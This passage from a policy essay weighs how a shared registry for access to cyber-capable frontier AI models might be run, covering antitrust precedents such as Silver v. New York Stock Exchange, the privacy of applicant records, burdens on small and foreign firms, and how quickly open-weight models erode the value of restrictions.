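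A public authority does not sell models, and it can use intelligence that developers lack. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt make this case for government leadership in *Advancing America’s Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. They want officials to negotiate access for federal agencies, contractors and critical infrastructure, rather than let developers choose which defenders get it. An authority could also publish its rules and let applicants appeal, but the federal trusted-partner list of 2026 offers neither published rules nor appeals. Officials may favour political allies, and foreign applicants have good reason to distrust a registry run by the US government.

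Others prefer broadly open access. Most defenders will never be on a selective list, and each check delays honest people who need help now. The researchers who coined "differential access" complained in Lawfare that neither Anthropic's small group nor OpenAI's wider tiers came with a concrete plan for helping the organisations that most need protection. Price can exclude those organisations even without a registry. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt estimate that Mythos costs roughly 25 times as much to run as smaller models.

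*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) favours rules for large AI developers over rules for particular models or uses. It warns that rules on use can discourage adoption by raising users' costs. A registry could do the same. However, rules for developers don't determine who should get access to a model that can write working attacks. Opening such a model to everyone would help attackers immediately, while a hospital might need months to fix the flaws the model finds.

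An independent non-profit seems best suited to run the registry, with developers supplying evidence and a public authority hearing final appeals. It would have less reason than a developer to exclude competitors and less reason than a government to exclude critics, though it would be slower than a developer and would need steady funding.

### When competitors exclude a company together

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Felstead explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so companies cannot defend them by pointing to benefits. Courts judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

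*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) shows the danger for a shared registry. Harold Silver, a securities dealer in Dallas, had private telephone lines to several members of the exchange. The exchange temporarily approved the lines in 1958, then ordered its members to disconnect them in February 1959. Silver got no notice or hearing, and the exchange refused to explain when he asked.

The Supreme Court ruled in Silver's favour. It said that cutting off a competitor jointly, as the exchange's members had done, would ordinarily be illegal per se. The exchange argued that securities law made it responsible for regulating its members. The Court accepted that this responsibility could justify some exclusions, but not one carried out without notice, reasons or a chance to reply.

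AI developers would have a weaker starting point than the exchange, because they have no statutory mandate to police customers together. A later case, *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), is more favorable to them. A buying cooperative had expelled a member without a hearing, and the Court held that the missing hearing did not by itself make the expulsion illegal. The per se rule generally applied only if the cooperative had market power or exclusive access to something competitors needed. A few developers that control the only models able to do certain work might fit that description.

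A fair hearing would therefore help a registry defend a ban, but would not guarantee that the ban was legal. Developers would be legally safer if they shared verified facts and made separate decisions. OpenAI acted alone when it gave notice to Cursor, and US law gives a single company much more freedom to choose its customers than it gives competitors acting together. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had agreed to cut Cursor off, SpaceX could have argued that its rivals were boycotting it.

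Felstead discusses a similar arrangement, in which developers promise an outside auditor that they will pause some work if any developer's model fails a safety test. A court might treat this as a joint restriction on output. An independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers argue that the court should apply the rule of reason, and the same features should help a registry. The Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and private companies can all bring antitrust cases, so informal reassurance from one agency would not remove the risk of a case.

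Sharing evidence carries less antitrust risk than agreeing on bans. Egan and Heim note that US authorities have said well-designed sharing of cyber-threat information is unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends explicit legal protection for developers when they share information about attacks on AI models through a centre that would include cloud companies and security agencies. This protection might not cover a joint decision to exclude a customer.

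### Privacy, small firms and foreign applicants

Egan and Heim's list of possible records includes owners' birth dates, home addresses and government ID numbers. Collecting these in one place would create a valuable target for thieves. The registry could reduce the damage from a theft by deleting document scans after verification and keeping only the result, although it might then struggle to recognise a banned owner who returned through another company. Keeping an encrypted identifier for each owner would partly solve this problem.

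The log of credential checks is also sensitive. It could show that a bank suddenly started using an incident-response model at three in the morning, which would suggest that its systems had been breached. If developers check credentials on their own servers, the registry doesn't need to receive the log.

A small firm has the most to gain from applying only once. If an application takes 40 hours of staff time, three separate applications would take the Nairobi firm 120 hours, or a quarter of a working week for all 12 employees. A large bank would barely notice 120 hours of work. A shared application would save the small firm 80 hours, but if the registry wrongly rejected the firm, it could not apply to another developer instead.

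Its documents may also be less familiar to the reviewer. CEPI, which funds vaccine development, wants clear, objective criteria for access to its pandemic-preparedness tools. Participants at a workshop it held with the World Health Organization in Nairobi in March 2026 also stressed that decisions about whom to trust should depend on local context. These aims can conflict, because a reviewer who adapts the rules to each country has more room for prejudice or favouritism. One solution is to publish several acceptable kinds of evidence for each requirement and have local reviewers check it.

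Institutions could vouch for applicants, as *Know Your Scientist* proposes, but this helps a university researcher much more than an independent tester. Carter and Butchello's lighter checks for API users are another option. A firm with few documents could start with limited, closely monitored access and earn more by using it responsibly.

### How long open-weight models leave

A rejected company can still download an open-weight model. According to Axios, the US government's framework explicitly does not restrict such models after their release.

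The value of a registry therefore depends partly on how far open-weight models lag behind. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt cite estimates that Chinese models are three to seven months behind American ones. The estimates are only a rough guide, because not every Chinese model is open-weight and the lag in hacking may differ from the general lag. They also cite a UK government assessment that AI cyber capabilities double every four months. At that rate, a model three months behind would have about 60% of the leader's capability, and a model seven months behind about 30%.

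Claude Mythos Preview appeared on 7 April 2026. If the estimates apply to it, a comparable Chinese model would have arrived between early July and early November. Anthropic opened a newer Mythos model to applicants on 6 October. By then, restricting the original may have lost much of its value.

Approval and setup use up part of defenders' lead. If approval takes two weeks and a firm needs another six to build the model into its work, a three-month lead leaves about five weeks of use, while a seven-month lead leaves about 22. A firm already on a shared registry could skip most of the approval time when the next model arrived. With a three-month lead, saving the full two weeks would increase the firm's time using the model by 40%.

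Defenders also need part of that time to fix the flaws they find. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt point out that hospitals and utilities run their systems all day and often cannot interrupt them to install a patch.

Closed models regain their lead over open-weight models with each stronger release, so the registry could remain useful even though each restriction becomes obsolete. Developers should review restrictions every few months and relax them once an open-weight model can do the same work. Otherwise, honest firms would still have to apply for access to capabilities that attackers could download.
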